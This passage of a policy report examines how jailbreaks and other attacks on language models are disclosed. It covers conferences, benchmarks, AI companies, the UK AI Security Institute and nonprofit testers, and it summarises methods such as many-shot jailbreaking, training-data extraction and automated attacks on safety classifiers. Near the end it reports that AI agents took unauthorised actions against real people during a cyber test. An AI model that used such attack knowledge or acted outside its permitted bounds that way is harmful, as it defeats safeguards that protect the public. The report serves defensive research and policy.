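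The case for releasing code is strongest when any competent programmer could easily rebuild the attack, because withholding the code then mostly inconveniences honest people. The case weakens as the attack becomes harder to reproduce and the help it unlocks becomes more dangerous. The 36% figure is little help in judging which papers had a strong case for release, because it combines authors who withheld code out of caution with authors who never got round to uploading it.

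Lent and colleagues accept that releasing code is sometimes inappropriate. In those cases, they ask authors to explain the decision in the paper and to consider whether to publish the attack at all if they are afraid to publish the code. This is a fair challenge to anyone who describes an attack in detail and treats withholding the code as a safeguard. But Lent and colleagues overlook that some conferences now let authors show code only to the people who need to check it.

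### What conferences require

USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, required every paper for the August 2026 meeting of its annual Security Symposium to include an appendix on ethics, with an analysis of who might be affected. Authors had to attest that they believed their research and their plans after publication were ethical. In a second appendix, they had to list the paper's artefacts and tell reviewers where to find them. They could withhold artefacts to stop others from using an attack before defences were in place, provided that they explained this. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX can immediately reject a paper that breaks the sharing rule, even after conditionally accepting it.

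USENIX's call for the 2027 symposium, issued in 2026, makes the ethics appendix voluntary, though strongly encouraged, and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors must still either provide artefacts or explain why they can't. "Adversarial risk" is an accepted reason for withholding artefacts from the public, and the new wording drops the reference to defences not yet in place. This change suits jailbreaks, which may never have a complete defence, but the rule no longer implies that secrecy should eventually end.

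When authors keep artefacts private, USENIX still asks them to share the artefacts with reviewers if at all possible, and the reviewers must keep them confidential. A few experts can then check that the attack works as described without anyone posting it online, which answers much of the worry about unverifiable claims. However, they check it only once, and later researchers who want to test a new defence against the attack don't get access to the artefacts.

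Authors can also ask for an embargo. A paper accepted in the first round for 2027 would normally appear after the final deadline of 14 January, but an embargo would delay it until the symposium opens on 11 August, almost seven months later. The call sets no minimum notice period for developers and refers authors to the previous year's ethics guidelines for help. Final versions must name all funding sources.

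These rules would not have bound the Carnegie Mellon group in July 2023, because it released a preprint. USENIX still allows authors to post preprints, give talks and disclose flaws to companies or the public while a paper is under review, so an author can promise the conference an embargo when the attack is already online. Many jailbreak papers would not go to USENIX in any case, because it asks for machine-learning work that matters to the security of whole systems and may reject other machine-learning papers without review.

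Those papers go to conferences on machine learning or language processing. Lent and colleagues report that strict ethics requirements are not yet the norm in language processing research, and they urge researchers to plan for possible harm before starting a study rather than add a statement at the end. The 41 papers that did not mention ethics had all passed peer review. Whether a developer is warned before an academic attack is published depends mainly on the judgement of the researchers who found it.

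### Benchmarks as a form of release

A benchmark lets researchers compare models or attacks on equal terms. It contains a set of harmful requests, a way of grading the answers and often a collection of attacks, so publishing one can release all of this material at once. HarmBench, an early example, offered a common framework for comparing automated attacks and models' resistance to them. JailbreakBench added a fixed list of requests and an open collection of attacks. According to Maple and colleagues, its creators made open release a condition for submitting an attack.

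Open release helped reproducibility, but besides the risk of misuse, it means developers can train their models on the test requests and tune the models' answers to satisfy the grading program. According to a review cited by Maple and colleagues, most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifetime. To try to avoid this, one group of benchmark builders restricts access to its dataset and issues new versions, and another generates new prompts. MLCommons splits the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its ordinary safety test into a public set for practice and a private set for the official score.

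MLCommons withheld all the attack material for its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0. The test has 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. The researchers implemented twelve attacks but dropped one from the report because the grader could not handle it. They give results by hazard and by broad category of attack only as averages across all eight models.

MLCommons took all eleven existing attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Keeping their names secret therefore hides little from someone who reads the literature. It does hide which known attacks still work best, and knowing this would save an attacker some time. The secrecy probably does more to protect the test, because a developer that knew which attacks it used could train against those and neglect the rest.

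MLCommons does not publish results for individual models on individual hazards because it cannot yet give a reliable margin of error for them, a reason that has little to do with misuse. The grader makes more mistakes than the target allows and gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and 24 requests are a small sample. The consortium plans to publish these figures once they are reliable, but for weapons capable of mass harm it expects never to publish more than averages across models. Child-safety experts advised it that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so those organisations will lack useful information at least until the measurements improve.

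MLCommons would also withhold the exact prompts from developers, telling them only in general terms how a model fails and which protection is affected. The events of 2023 lend this some support, since the companies blocked the strings in the paper but their models remained vulnerable to thousands of others. A general description makes a superficial fix harder, but it also gives developers less to act on, and a developer that disputes a bad grade cannot simply rerun the test.

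The arrangement gives developers little power to suppress a result. All eight models were open-weight, so under the consortium's policy a maker could have declined publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. The arrangement is weaker on independent checking. Maple and colleagues report only one review of the attack code, by a member organisation, and the study's authors include employees of Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind. Outsiders need the consortium's permission to examine the evidence behind the grades, whereas anyone can download the Carnegie Mellon paper's code to test its findings.

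## AI companies that publish attacks on their own and rivals' models

Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, the two Google DeepMind researchers who joined the revised Carnegie Mellon paper, were working on a separate attack on ChatGPT in the summer of 2023. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice, about thirty times as long as the Carnegie Mellon group had allowed. Since then, staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published attacks on their employers' models, on rivals' models and on defences proposed by academics. The companies pay for this work and presumably have to approve its publication. They also buy attacks from outsiders through bounties.

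### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT recite passages of its training data, some of which contained real people's contact details. Seven of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind and the other three at universities. The team recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200 in queries. The attack got round training that was supposed to stop ChatGPT from repeating such text, but it was not a jailbreak in the usual sense because the model gave no dangerous help.

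The group's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the dates. Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July while working on another paper. On 31 July, a first analysis showed that long stretches of ChatGPT's output matched a public dataset. The group sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. It also sent drafts to the makers of the open models it had studied.

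The paper justifies the 90 days only by calling it the standard timeline for disclosing flaws. Ninety days is twice CERT/CC's normal embargo and the longest that Lent and colleagues recommend. If Google's staff had chosen their own deadline, OpenAI could have suspected a commercial motive. Using a deadline from software security made that harder to allege.

The rule didn't fit this case well. It doesn't say how soon a finder must report a flaw, and the group took a month to do so after it understood this one. In early August, other people independently came across the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it, although they didn't realise the text was training data. The flaw was therefore partly public before OpenAI received the draft.

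Deciding what counted as a fix was harder. On the day of publication, the researchers warned that OpenAI could easily block their prompt, but that other prompts might expose the underlying flaw, which was the model's memory of its training text. OpenAI did block the prompt. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that a variation still worked, including on GPT-4, which the original paper had not covered. They described it in *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), a report for the file-storage company Dropbox. Dropbox told OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for a 90-day disclosure period, but had changed its filter by 29 January and let Dropbox publish on 19 March.

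OpenAI needed far less than ninety days to block a prompt, but stopping a language model from memorising text would probably take far longer than that. The group still judged that it was "now safe to share this finding", which was reasonable for the prompt it had reported but optimistic about variations on it.

OpenAI's fix may not have reached every copy of the model at once. According to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter still had some success with the attack around the time of publication, using the version Microsoft offered through its cloud. A developer may have to wait for partners that run its model on their own servers to apply a fix. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that OpenAI also began to flag requests like the researchers' as violations of its terms. That may deter some misuse, but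 it also discourages honest people from checking whether the fix works.

### Part of a commercial model, 2024

The 90-day rule worked better the next time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with ordinary customer access could recover one layer of a commercial model, a small part of the parameters that its developer keeps secret. For two of OpenAI's smaller, older models, this cost less than $20. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The attack exposes a trade secret but doesn't make the model give harmful help, so it is relevant here mainly for how the researchers and companies handled it.

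According to the web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a working version in November and in December notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, plus several others in case a variant worked there. Google changed its service after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers posted the paper on 11 March.

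The researchers asked OpenAI's permission before extracting any parameters from its models, then checked the results with the company and deleted the data. They published the method but, under their disclosure agreement, left out the size of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. This omission protected OpenAI's business more than it hindered attackers.

This flaw suited a deadline because it came from an optional setting in the companies' services, which they could restrict without retraining a model. Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered the setting. The changes made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. The case is good evidence that 90 days can be enough to repair the service around a model, but it provides little evidence about jailbreaks, which usually exploit the model's own behaviour.

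### Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024

Three weeks later, on 2 April, Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which describes a jailbreak that the company had not fully fixed. The technique exploits the very long inputs that newer models accept, and it worked on Anthropic's own models and on those of other companies.

Anthropic could have prevented the attack entirely by limiting the length of inputs, as Google and OpenAI had restricted their optional setting. But long inputs were a major selling point, and Anthropic wanted customers to keep them. When it trained the model to refuse such prompts, the attack still worked with longer ones. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic had some protections running when it published the attack and was still working on others.

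The company had briefed other developers in advance and shared the details confidentially with many researchers at universities and competing companies. Its announcement doesn't date the discovery or the briefings, so outsiders can't tell how long rivals had to prepare. It also doesn't mention whether any of them had a defence in place by 2 April.

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing, including that the jailbreak was hard to fix and that more researchers working on it would find a solution sooner. Coordinated disclosure normally delays publication until there is a fix, whereas Anthropic published partly to get one. The argument is sensible when nobody has a complete solution, though the confidential briefings had already reached many of the people best placed to find one.

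Another reason for publishing was that the technique was simple and resembled earlier work, so others would probably discover it soon. The Carnegie Mellon group had made much the same argument about its attack, but the argument is stronger for many-shot jailbreaking, which a reader can understand from a short description and use without special code. Anthropic also hoped to encourage developers and researchers to share such findings openly with one another.

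Finally, it argued that existing models did not pose catastrophic risks but future ones might, so it was better to work on jailbreaks early. This reason for publishing weakens as models improve, as does the Carnegie Mellon group's claim that its attack added little harm.

### The joint paper of October 2025

By 2025 Nasr had moved to OpenAI and Carlini to Anthropic, and they worked with researchers at Google DeepMind to attack 12 defences that other people had published. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The creators of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, typically because they had tested against fixed lists of old attacks or with little computing power. Nine of the paper's 14 authors worked for the three companies.

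The group also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and an automated attack both tried 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of them.

Only two of the 12 defences were aimed at jailbreaks. The other ten were aimed at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. One of the two jailbreak defences, Circuit Breakers, failed in every test. Its team included Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson of the 2023 Carnegie Mellon paper. The 12 also included Model Armor, a commercial product from Google, but not the classifiers that protect Claude. The results are therefore strong evidence that a defence shouldn't be trusted just because its creators report a low attack success rate, but weaker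 evidence about the combined safeguards that a large developer uses.

The tests also assumed a strong attacker, with plenty of computing power and, in some cases, the published description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all and did not try to measure how hard it was to break. They accept that filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The paper describes the group's methods and includes sample attacks, some of them truncated. In their ethics statement, the researchers concede that others could misuse the automated attack but argue that secrecy would be more dangerous, because developers would keep relying on defences that only appear to work. The researchers told the companies whose models they used in the contest about its purpose and scope. The statement does not mention notifying the creators of the 12 defences. A lack of notice would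 matter more for a product with customers than for a research prototype that nobody relies on. Google presumably knew about the attack on Model Armor, since six of its employees co-wrote the paper.

### Private exchange between companies

Companies can also warn one another without publishing anything. Anthropic gave an early public sign of this in 2023, when it said in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers needed a way to tell each other about significant risks and remedies, and that it was piloting one with other AI labs. The statement does not name the labs or describe a case.

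The Frontier Model Forum later formalized such exchanges. In March 2025, it reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, including jailbreaks, and about threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement focuses on risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons capable of mass harm and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum had already helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

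Rivals need an agreement for this partly because competition law limits what they may tell each other. They also share less if they fear that a report will lead to a penalty or lawsuit or help a competitor, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement therefore limits recipients to nine kinds of use, all related to safety and security. For example, a company may use a rival's report to improve its own safeguards, but not to advertise that its model is safer.

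The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, is not among them. Researchers at universities and non-profits are also outside the agreement, so their findings reach the channel only if a member passes them on. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading developers, and in May it was still working on this.

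It is hard to judge how much the members use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" (collections of jailbreaks). The May brief credits the exchange with concrete improvements to safety and security. Neither document gives the number of reports, the time recipients took to respond or an example of a jailbreak fixed as a result. The agreement is clearly in use, but the evidence that it works comes from the organisation that runs it.

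Legal uncertainty may still hold the companies back. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export control law. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three firms were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from their models to build their own. This copying costs the companies money, and Meserole argues that it is also a safety problem because the copies acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards.

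Cooperation widened in the autumn. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). The three companies also planned to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

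In November the Forum proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on one used in software security. It grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared scale could make private warnings more useful by helping a company that receives a collection of jailbreaks decide which to deal with first.

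### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Researchers at AI companies have advantages that most academics lack. Anthropic could test its remedies for many-shot jailbreaking on its own systems before publishing. The researchers who recovered part of OpenAI's models had a co-author at OpenAI, and the company confirmed their results. People also move between these companies and keep writing papers together, so they know whom to contact.

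But a company can gain from publishing a rival's weakness and lose from publishing its own. In the 2023 case, a team mostly of Google staff wrote that it was "wild" that its attack on ChatGPT worked and that someone should have found it earlier. The criticism was fair, but it was also convenient for Google, whose chatbot competed with ChatGPT. The later cases are less one-sided. Much the same team reported in 2024 that a Google model was vulnerable, and Anthropic demonstrated many-shot jailbreaking on its own Claude 2.0, though it had already released Claude 3.

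These examples don't show whether companies hide their worst failures. Even a company that publishes attacks on its own models has some control over when it does so. Anthropic published the many-shot jailbreaking attack once it had protections running on its own systems, and it may have waited for them. Waiting is responsible towards users, but it can also make the company that announces a shared weakness look better prepared than its competitors.

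A fixed deadline limits this discretion, which may be a better reason for companies to adopt one than the time it allows for a fix. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, sets no strict timeline. OpenAI normally publishes only with the owner's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it if, for example, the owner does not respond or attackers are already using the flaw. The policy does not mention jailbreaks of rivals' models. If companies applied the same rule to those, two rivals that knew each other's weaknesses could both stay silent indefinitely, and each would have a commercial reason to do so.

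The Forum has announced no deadline for members to fix a shared jailbreak or make it public. Secrecy may be right for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon and has no good fix. For less dangerous jailbreaks, secrecy leaves customers and outside researchers dependent on companies that have an interest in keeping quiet. Sharing jailbreaks privately also does not guarantee that a dispute stays private. Amazon and Anthropic were both members at the time of Amazon's report on Fable 5, which preceded a government directive to suspend access to the model.

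## Government: the UK AI Security Institute's limited release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, attacks the same safeguards as the companies' own researchers, but taxpayers fund it and it has no model to sell. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack on classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. It warned both companies before the announcement and did not release the code.

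Developers give AISI access voluntarily. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying tools and safeguard details that are not public. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers models at several stages of development, internal security information and data about the classifiers, and that it had changed its defences in response to their findings (summarised in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Academics who attack a public chatbot do not get this access.

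However, AISI is not fully independent of the companies. A developer that dislikes what AISI publishes can stop sending it models, and OpenAI contributes to one of its grant programmes. AISI also gains from striking results, as any research group does, and its announcement of the February attack ends with a job advertisement.

### The case for borrowing from software disclosure

AISI had already considered how developers should handle jailbreaks that outsiders find. In September 2025 it published *From bugs to bypasses* with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. Robert Kirk of AISI and an NCSC technical director named only as Kate S asked how much of the NCSC's guidance on ordinary software flaws would work for safeguards. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they drew on AISI's experience testing safeguards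 and judging a Gray Swan contest.

They broadly favoured programmes that invite the public to report jailbreaks, with or without a reward. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they expected the reports to help keep safeguards effective after a model's launch, and the programmes to encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers somewhere to practise. But sorting the reports could be expensive, a company without mature security management might mishandle them, and having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

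They advised companies to define what counts as a success, to deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders to look for more, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each a unique identifier. An identifier helps when a prompt works only some of the time, because the developer can still find the exchange in which it worked.

Kirk and Kate S raised but did not answer the harder questions of how companies should fix the weaknesses, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models, and how public the programmes should be. They carried over software disclosure's approach to receiving reports but left the question of publishing them largely unsettled.

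Piao, Li and Woods found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) that 36% of the AI companies they studied had no channel for reporting flaws and that only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

### The release of February 2026

Five months later, AISI had to decide how open to be about a jailbreak of its own. On 17 February 2026, its post *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced a paper by Xander Davies and colleagues on an automated attack. The attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Human attackers had fully succeeded against Anthropic's system only once before. Each company confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had achieved as much against its system.

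The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. That is close to CERT/CC's normal embargo and about half the notice that Google's researchers gave OpenAI in 2023. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute's help. But the institute's disclosure statement covers only the companies whose systems it tested. Other developers that rely on similar classifiers may not have learned of the attack until publication.

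AISI published a general description of the method, the success rates and advice on defence, but withheld the code, the attack strings and some details of the algorithm. It chose to publish partly because no single patch would remove the weakness, so waiting for a complete fix could have meant waiting indefinitely. It also thought the idea was natural enough that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring something similar. Finally, it said defenders needed to know that judging each request separately was not enough, and that they should also look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

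The Carnegie Mellon group and Anthropic had also argued that others would soon find their attacks. This argument supports a limited release more than it supports releasing working code. If capable attackers are likely to find the attacks anyway, withholding details mainly hinders less capable ones, the people Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop.

But withholding the details also hinders defenders. AISI says the attack matters to anyone trying to secure an AI system, yet small developers cannot run it against their own classifiers. They have to accept the advice on monitoring without being able to test whether following it helps. Anthropic and OpenAI could test their defences because AISI worked with them privately.

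AISI said both companies had developed measures against this particular attack and that it was still helping to improve and test them when it published. Anthropic also gave the researchers early findings about possible defences. AISI gave no figures for how well the new measures worked and did not say the problem was solved.

The experiment also left out one of the companies' existing defences, account bans. AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, but repeated attempts from an ordinary account would probably have got it closed. The exemption makes sense in a study of classifiers, since a ban would have ended the experiment before it measured much. The institute had also spent months developing the attack. The result is therefore strong evidence that the classifiers could be defeated, but weaker evidence that a criminal could have defeated all of a company's safeguards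 together.

### Could someone rebuild the attack from the paper?

Most researchers who withhold code can only guess how much their written description gives away. To find out, AISI watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public text, and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research and development.

The check addresses Lent and colleagues' doubts about withholding code, because it measures how much the written description helps an attacker. Other groups could copy it fairly easily, since they would need only a few competent colleagues who had not worked on the attack.

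However, AISI's brief account of the check does not state how many engineers took part, how long they had or how far they got. A failure after two days would be much less reassuring than one after two months. The engineers presumably also had less reason to persist than someone planning a crime. A check like this can reveal that a text gives away too much if the engineers succeed, but their failure shows only that they could not do it in the time they had.

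A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's assistance. An unaided team would probably need longer, but several weeks is not a long time if the weakness has no complete fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about five days trying to apply the technique to safeguards like Fable 5's. It found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single questions. Missing details, improved safeguards or a shortage of time may explain why it did not find one.

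CNAS nevertheless credits the technique with starting "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". Its examples are a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI found within six hours in April 2026, and the institute's later work on Fable 5. AISI invented the technique and still has everything it withheld, so these successes show the institute's skill but give little indication of whether the paper has helped anyone else.

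The check will also become outdated, because AISI tested human engineers in early 2026 or before, and AI systems that write code have since become much better at this kind of work. In October 2026, AISI published a study on whether such systems could re-create biological AI tools from limited published information, and what that would mean for attempts to restrict access to the tools. The same question applies to its attack paper. AISI can repeat the check with newer coding agents, but it cannot take back the published text if the result changes.

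A limited release also depends on the institute's security, because it now holds a working attack that others would want. In the summer of 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. Ticong counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Agents acting outside a test is a different failure from someone stealing an attack, but preventing either depends on how well the institute isolates its systems. In October AISI described changes to its security and the work that remained.

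### The statement on Fable 5

AISI released much less about Fable 5, and much faster. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026. That day Davies, who leads the institute's red team, posted on X that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the post. Within a few hours, the team had got harmful answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. The quoted passages include no prompts and don't describe the method.

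Anthropic knew about the findings before the launch, since it published them in its launch-day system card. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has said when AISI reported them. Anthropic probably had only days of warning, because AISI tested the final launch version of the safeguards in what it called a compressed window. That was not enough time to train and test a new classifier, and testing of the safeguards was still under way when the model came out. Anthropic launched anyway and said it would keep improving the system.

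The developer, rather than the finder, set the date, and the statement appeared without a fix, so this was not coordinated disclosure in the usual sense. Attackers gained little beyond the knowledge that a skilled team could make progress within days. Customers and other governments learned something useful about a product that Anthropic was advertising as well protected. Anthropic had written that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but they only partly did.

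The version of the statement in the system card includes three qualifications that SiliconANGLE does not quote: the team could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks, the results were interim, and the time taken should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict the model three days later, SiliconANGLE first connected the order to the institute's post, then added that the *Wall Street Journal* had traced it to a report from Amazon. Anthropic also attributes the order to Amazon's report. Because Davies had disclosed no details, outsiders could not easily tell the two jailbreaks apart.

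At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. So AISI had made progress but had not found one by then, as far as Anthropic knew or was willing to say.

### The American counterpart

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models and safeguards before release, sometimes together with AISI. CAISI appears to publish less than AISI about the safeguards of American companies. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair, and the public knows its verdict mainly through Anthropic, which reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That doesn't show how long they tried or what they managed to get. AISI's findings also appeared in a document that Anthropic controlled, but in the institute's own words and with its qualifications.

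CAISI publishes more about foreign models. In spring 2026 it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. CAISI and AISI later jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model. These evaluations measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards resist attack. CAISI can also download an open-weight model without asking its maker, so publishing doesn't put its access at risk.

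CNAS proposes expanding CAISI's role so that it and the National Security Agency receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and authorise public disclosure. *Policy Pulse* wrote of AISI's GPT-5.5 finding that a universal jailbreak may call for coordination among several companies. The CNAS proposal would help with this because a government body could warn all of them at once.

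But the proposal would also give the government a say over publication, and CNAS leaves open whether an independent researcher would need the government's permission. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which issued the order against Fable 5. A developer might hesitate to report its own weaknesses to CAISI when the department can take its product off the market. AISI has no such power over an American company, so American developers may be more willing to report weaknesses to it.

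AISI's access also depended on the US government. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, the version of its newest model for vetted users. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described this as the company's choice. Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. A senior official told Politico that the White House did so "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

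On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. If AISI could test models only after launch, it could still find flaws, but developers would be fixing them in products already in use.

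## Nonprofit testers: FAR.AI and Transluce

Nonprofit testers have neither a government's budget nor a model of their own to sell. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research group founded in Berkeley, California, ranked four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards. A month later Transluce, an American charity that evaluates AI systems, published rules for when it would warn a developer before disclosing a flaw.

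FAR.AI has ties to some of the companies it assesses. Besides its $30 million from several funders, it has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped set up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FAR.AI also tests models before release for many developers, but they don't name the clients or disclose any fees. Transluce could do similar work, since its rules cover evaluations in which a developer grants privileged access under an NDA.

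### How FAR.AI ranked the models

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They collected 67 known tricks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combined them into complete attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500.

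The attacks carried harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team first tested each combination on eight requests per field. If it succeeded on at least half of a field's requests, the team tested it on 24 new ones and, if it passed again, on the field's full set of 72. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set. It then used the results of the random draw to estimate how much an attacker with the same software would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak.

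| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The conditions were nearly identical, but Claude and GPT did the first stage at a medium reasoning level, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have helped Grok and Gemini, the two models that did badly.

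FAR.AI used automated graders to judge which attacks succeeded. Measured against human judgements of 600 answers, the graders counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed about 24% of real successes. If that miss rate held throughout, an attack that worked on every request would have scored only about 76%, barely above the threshold, so FAR.AI probably undercounted the universal jailbreaks. However, neither the graders nor the human judges checked whether the instructions would work in practice. The 385 jailbreaks of Grok produced specific, relevant answers to dangerous questions, but some of those answers may be wrong.

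The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. They presumably also include what each developer charges for its model, in which case a model that is expensive to query looks better defended than an equally weak cheap one. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what $58 bought by claiming that the attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every field. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and none of the expert combinations was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

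The clean results for Claude and GPT also cover only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model through repeated queries, including Carnegie Mellon's 2023 attack and AISI's attack on classifiers, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that did make GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI had recently tested the safeguards of the Claude and GPT families. If it had shown Anthropic and OpenAI similar attacks before, their models had an advantage in this test. The companies' users would still be safer, but the ranking would be a poorer guide to how well the models resist attacks the companies had not seen. Helping to fund FAR.AI doesn't seem to have secured a high ranking, since Google also helped set up the fund that gave FAR.AI a grant, and Google's model came third.

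### Publishing a ranking instead of a method

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their defences. It also gave the affected companies full transcripts of successful attacks. The disclosure statement doesn't give the dates, but FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and launched the leaderboard on 29 July, so SpaceXAI had at most a little over two weeks to respond before the launch. Google may have had up to a month, because FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June. The statement includes no replies from the companies, so it is unclear whether any of them disputed a result or fixed anything before the launch.

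The public report describes the tricks by category but withholds which ones worked best. It shows two abridged answers without the prompts that produced them. Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

Publishing a ranking of models carries a different risk from publishing an attack method. Anyone who has the method can repeat the attack until the developer blocks it, so even a few weeks' delay in publishing may prevent harm. A ranking can help an attacker pick a target, and Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model may look for another. The ranking is most useful to people with little skill, because anyone able to build the attacks could find the weakest of the four models by trying them all.

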